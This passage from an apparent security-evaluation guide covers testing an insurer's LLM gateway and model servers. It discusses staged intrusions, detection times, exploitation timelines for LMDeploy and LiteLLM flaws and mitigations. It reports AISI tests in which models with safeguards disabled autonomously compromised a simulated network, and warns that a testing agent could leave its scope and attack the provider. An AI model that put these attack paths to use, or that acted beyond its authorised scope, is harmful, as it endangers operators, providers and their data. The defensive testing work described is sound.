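| The gateway starts a command shell | Have the staging gateway open a shell that prints a marker word | An alert naming the gateway as the program that started the shell |
| Another program reads the gateway's secrets | Fill the staging gateway with fake keys, then read its environment variables, memory and settings file | An alert naming the program that read them |
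| The model server contacts an unusual address | Make it fetch a link on the callback server and another on an internal test machine | An alert with the destination and the program |
| Someone uses a provider key from a new place | Use a separate key with a low spending cap from a home connection | An alert from the provider, or usage missing from the gateway's log |
| Someone changes a route | Point an unused model name at a test server, once through the gateway and once in its database | An alert with the old and new addresses |

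The staging copy has to send its records to the same monitoring system as the live one, or the test won't check the live alerts. In the second test, monitoring may also record nothing if the code runs inside the gateway's own process, because such code can read the gateway's environment variables without opening a file or touching another program. The insurer would then learn of the theft only when the thief used a fake key.

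Sysdig's *How attackers exploited LMDeploy LLM Inference Engines in 12 hours* (2026) recommends an alert whenever a model server connects to a private address or to its own machine, because normal operation should involve no such connections. That rule is too strict for a server that runs as several processes, which may connect to each other this way. The insurer should first record the server's connections over a normal week and exclude those it can explain from the alert. A connection to the cloud service that issues credentials is a more reliable sign of an attack, since the insurer's server may never need one.

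Suppose the insurer's first test gives these times, all measured from the staged action:

| Action | Alert | Response | Access stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway started a shell | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Another program read the settings file | None | None | Not stopped |
| Model server contacted the callback server | 2 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| Provider key used from a home connection | 14 hours | 14 hours 20 minutes | 14 hours 38 minutes |
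| Route changed in the database | 45 minutes | 55 minutes | 70 minutes |

The alert about the callback server worked, but it went to a mailbox that nobody reads at night. The insurer learned about the provider key from a daily usage report. Lee cites a campaign in which attackers first used stolen credentials after nine minutes, and the insurer stopped nothing in the table that quickly.

The evaluator can convert these times into harm. If handlers send 60 prompts an hour, a changed route that lasts 70 minutes gives an attacker 70 prompts. The insurer compares its routes with the approved copy once an hour. Comparing them every five minutes would limit the attacker to 30 prompts, even if the response still took 25 minutes. The evaluator should repeat the tests at night without warning the people on duty, but one manager must know about them so that nobody shuts down the claims department because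 of a test.

### A detector trained on simulated attacks

A model provider has a harder problem than the insurer, because a thief with a stolen key can look like any busy customer. Lee built a detector for this situation. No public collection of labelled attacks existed to train it on, so Lee simulated ordinary users and eight kinds of attacker, including groups of accounts that adapt when the provider limits them. The detector combines many small decision trees and uses signals that a provider could log, such as the number of requests over the past week and the devices that accounts share.

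Lee scored the detector by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.032, the share of sessions that are attacks. The detector scored 0.993 against the simulation's true labels, but only 0.313 against the late, incomplete and sometimes wrong labels that a security team would usually have. Lee concludes that the detector was more accurate than those labels. That is correct inside the simulation, where the truth is known, but a real provider with only the poor labels could not tell this detector from a bad one.

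The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, one detector found 99.3% of attack sessions, and 77% of its alarms were correct. If only one session in 1,000 were an attack, about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

The detector was weaker at recognising that a key had been stolen. Its F1 score for this class, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.45 with the simplest decision rule. The rule that worked best across all classes lowered the score to 0.34, while another raised it to 0.61. Lee also leaves open how far the detector's results reflect assumptions built into the simulation, and expects real traffic to be harder.

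The insurer doesn't need anything like this for its own provider key. Only the gateway should use that key, so a call from any other address is suspicious. If the provider doesn't report callers' addresses, the insurer can compare the provider's token count with the gateway's every few minutes and investigate if the provider's count is higher.

### From disclosure to the first attack

A patching schedule should take account of how quickly attackers use new flaws. Sysdig recorded the timing for the flaw that let LMDeploy's image loader fetch internal addresses:

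| Event in April 2026 (UTC) | Time until the first recorded attack |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 15:09: the project publishes an advisory in its own code repository | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| 20 April, 21:16: the flaw gets an entry in the US vulnerability database | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| 21 April, 15:04: GitHub adds the advisory to its main list | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| 22 April, 03:35: someone attacks Sysdig's decoy | |

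Sysdig counts the 12.5 hours from the advisory's appearance on GitHub's main list because advisories in individual repositories are hard to search. A company that followed LMDeploy's repository would have had three more days to act. The 12.5 hours may overstate how long everyone was safe, because Sysdig set up its decoy only after the main listing, so it could not have seen an attack before then.

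No public attack code existed at the time, but the advisory named the vulnerable file, the parameter and the missing check. Sysdig argues that such an advisory is enough for a language model to write a working attack, though it doesn't show that this attacker used one. The attacker made ten requests in eight minutes, looking for cloud credentials, two databases and an administrative interface. The first attack on the SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's key check came about 36 hours after disclosure.

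If P is the time until the insurer installs a fix and E the time until the first attack, the period of exposure is:

exposure = max(0, P − E)

If a company patches every seven days and an advisory appears just after it has patched, it waits 168 hours for its next round of patches. It would be exposed for about 155 of those hours in the LMDeploy case and 132 in the LiteLLM case.

That is the worst case. If the advisory is equally likely to appear at any point in a cycle of C hours, the average exposure is (C − E)² / 2C, or about 72 hours for LMDeploy. The weekly update would come before the first attack only about 7% of the time. With daily patching, the worst case falls to 11.5 hours. These figures measure how long attackers have an opportunity, not the chance of a break-in, because an early attack on a decoy doesn't mean that every server is attacked at the same time.

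### When no patch can arrive in time

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants companies to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The insurer can't always patch that fast, because it tries each update on the staging copy first and some flaws become public before a fix exists. It needs temporary measures that someone can apply the same evening:

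1. Remove the vulnerable interface from the internet, or let only the portal connect to it.
2. Turn off the vulnerable feature. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests a proxy that removes image links, or disabling image models altogether. The insurer's handlers could describe a damaged roof in words for a day.
3. Block outgoing connections that the server doesn't need. On an Amazon cloud machine, also require IMDSv2, the version of the credential service that demands a session token. A flaw that can only fetch a link can't obtain one.
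4. Search the logs back to the project's first advisory, and replace every credential that an exposed server could have revealed.
5. Give each measure an owner and an expiry date, so that a rule written in a hurry doesn't become permanent.

To test how quickly the team responds to a new vulnerability, the evaluator announces a made-up flaw in image handling at 5 p.m. on a Friday and measures the time until the staging server refuses an image link. A response time over 12 hours would have been too slow to protect LMDeploy.

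### Why a severity score misranks a system

The Hacker News (2026) gives the LMDeploy flaw a severity score of 7.5, which is high but not critical. When Sysdig wrote about the flaw, it was also missing from CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. A company that rushed fixes only for critical or listed flaws would have left this one for the weekly update.

The score also doesn't account for the credentials on the machine or any second flaw that removes the need for a login, as the Starlette flaw did for LiteLLM. Many serious findings have no score because they are mistakes in a company's own settings.

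Suppose the insurer's evaluator has three findings left to rank. A development team's trial gateway, missing from the original map, still accepts the example admin key and holds the live provider key. The assistant still searches all the indexer's files without checking the handler's rights. Finally, departments still share a cache on the model server. The evaluator gives each finding 1 to 3 points on four questions, with 3 the worst:

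| Finding | Reach | Ease | Exposure | Difficulty of detection | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default admin key | 3: provider account, new keys, the trial gateway's prompts | 3: one request with a published key | 2: anyone on the office network | 2: the log records the changes but not who made them | 10 | 36 |
| Over-wide indexer account | 3: passages from 50,000 files | 3: an ordinary question | 2: any handler | 3: the document store's log looks normal | 11 | 54 |
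| Cache timing leak | 1: confirms a text the attacker already has | 1: many careful measurements | 1: staff who can send prompts to the shared server | 3: the requests look ordinary | 6 | 3 |

The indexer account ranks first by either method, but the points are labels, not measurements. Adding them makes the cache leak look more than half as bad as the indexer account, only because the leak is hard to detect, while multiplying them makes it look negligible. Giving both findings 3 for reach implies that reading colleagues' claims is as bad as spending the company's money. Neither method can establish that, so the insurer's managers must judge it. If the trial gateway were open to the internet, its exposure score would rise to 3, and it would tie with the indexer account on both totals.

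Two people should score the findings separately and discuss the differences, which often come from facts that only one of them knew. They should also look for findings that an attacker could combine. Twenty findings make 190 pairs, but most need no attention, because a pair matters only if one finding provides something needed to exploit the other. Here, an attacker who controls the trial gateway could change where it sends prompts. If a developer connected that gateway to the index for a demonstration, the attacker could also read claim files.

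Repairs can follow a different order from the ranking. Changing the admin key takes minutes, but checking a handler's rights at each search requires programming. The insurer should change the key today, close the index to callers without a key, and start on the rights check. The cache needs only a salt for each department, which can wait for the next routine update.

### What the frameworks ask for

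Auditors and customers may want to know which recognised framework the evaluation followed. NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI, published in December 2025, applies the goals of its general Cybersecurity Framework, such as detection and recovery, to AI systems. NIST's control overlays project, begun in August 2025, selects and adapts safeguards from its existing catalogue. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of common risks, and its 2025 list for language-model applications includes prompt injection, supply-chain faults, excessive permissions for agents and uncontrolled resource use. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems.

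| Framework | How it helps the evaluator | What it leaves to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's profile | Shows whether a whole area, such as recovery, is missing | How fast detection and recovery must be |
| NIST's control overlays | Suggest specific safeguards | Proof that each works on this system |
| OWASP's lists | Show whether the tests cover common faults | Which fault matters most here |
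| MITRE ATLAS | Suggests attacks and gives them standard names | How well a defence must perform |
| EU AI Act | Sets a legal duty for high-risk systems | The choice of tests and pass marks |

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including protection against tampered training data and inputs designed to cause errors. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list includes pricing life and health insurance. An assistant that helps staff read roofers' invoices is probably not on it, but the insurer's lawyers should confirm this, especially if the assistant also handles medical claims.

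Zhou and colleagues observe that such frameworks list risks without evaluating particular defences. None of them requires proof of which model ran, so an insurer could meet all of its formal requirements and still pay for a model it never received. These documents change often, so the evaluation report should give the edition and date of each one it uses.

### Calling the evaluation complete

An evaluator can always find something else to test, so the evaluator and the insurer should agree on the conditions for stopping before they begin. Reasonable conditions for this system are:

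- Every interface, data path and credential on the final map has a test result or a written reason for its absence. The final map includes whatever the tests uncovered, such as the forgotten Ollama server.
- For each serious finding, the evaluator has repeated the original test after the repair and seen it fail to work, or a named manager has accepted the risk until a stated date.
- Staff noticed and stopped every staged action within the agreed time, at least once outside office hours.
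- The team has replaced every credential in a drill and confirmed that the old ones no longer work.
- For tests that depend on chance, such as prompt injection, the result is below the limit set in advance.

A repeat test should also cover similar parts of the system. A tester who repeated only the original request would have missed the newer vLLM routes that still leaked memory addresses.

The report should let another evaluator repeat the work, so it needs the written permissions, the exact builds, the dates and the map. Each finding needs its evidence, its reach, the reasoning behind its rank and the name of whoever is responsible for the repair. Tests that found nothing need as much detail, including the number of trials and wordings. A list of what nobody tested, such as the provider's own servers, should appear near the beginning, where managers will see it. The report would also help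 an intruder, so it should contain no working credentials, and few people should have access to it.

A completed evaluation applies only to the system as it was. Some changes require new tests immediately:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the gateway or model server | Every route with each kind of key, damaged images, outgoing connections |
| New model or standing instructions | Leak tests with planted codes |
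| New connector or wider permission | Reach, access to other users' data, revocation |
| New provider, router or fallback rule | Routing, cache sharing, canaries |
| New advisory for a component in use | Whether the flaw works here, and any ranking that assumed it did not |
| Stolen credential or unexplained alert | Detection, and replacement of everything within the credential's reach |

### How often to retest as attacks get cheaper

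Even if the insurer changes nothing, its results go out of date as attackers improve. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December, reports AISI's hardest test of whether models can break into a network without human help. The test used a simulated company network with stronger security controls than an earlier one and no route that its builders had deliberately left open. Two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

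Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at $429. Both models did original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools. By the same calculation as in the leak tests, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions, at 95% confidence.

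Those conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI had turned off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The test therefore can't show whether the models would escape detection at the insurer. It does show that an intruder who already has a foothold in an unwatched network may now need very little money or skill to go further. AISI considers the result a lower bound on what the models can do.

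OpenAI gives the less restricted version only to approved security users, so many attackers will have to wait for models that anyone can download. In August 2026, The Decoder reported AISI's estimate that downloadable models trailed the leading models by about four months on cyber tests and about seven months on one simulated network attack. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match the December result between April and July 2027. The estimate comes from easier tests and could be wrong in either direction, but an insurer that retests only once a year could easily test too late.

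Reports of real attacks suggest what to test most often. In early November, British officials were worried about the surge in newly found flaws but had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). For now, attackers seem mostly to be finding familiar mistakes faster, so the insurer will probably gain more from daily checks for open interfaces and example keys than from occasional searches for unknown flaws.

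A reasonable schedule for the insurer would have a script scan for open interfaces, try the example keys and compare routes every day. The evaluator would repeat the leak tests, the staged intrusions and a full attack on the staging copy every three months, which is shorter than the four-month gap. The changes in the table above would trigger their own tests without waiting for the next scheduled round.

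The insurer can use models for this work too. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in a staging version of its research platform. The models helped staff find and fix several real problems, including a previously unknown one that let an attacker impersonate other users. If an attack on the insurer's staging copy cost $168, as in the simulated network, a weekly run would cost $8,736 a year. The real cost would be higher, because someone has to check the results and repair the faults. A testing agent needs the same written scope as a human tester and a firewall that enforces it. Otherwise, it could follow the gateway's fallback rule out of the staging copy and attack the provider.
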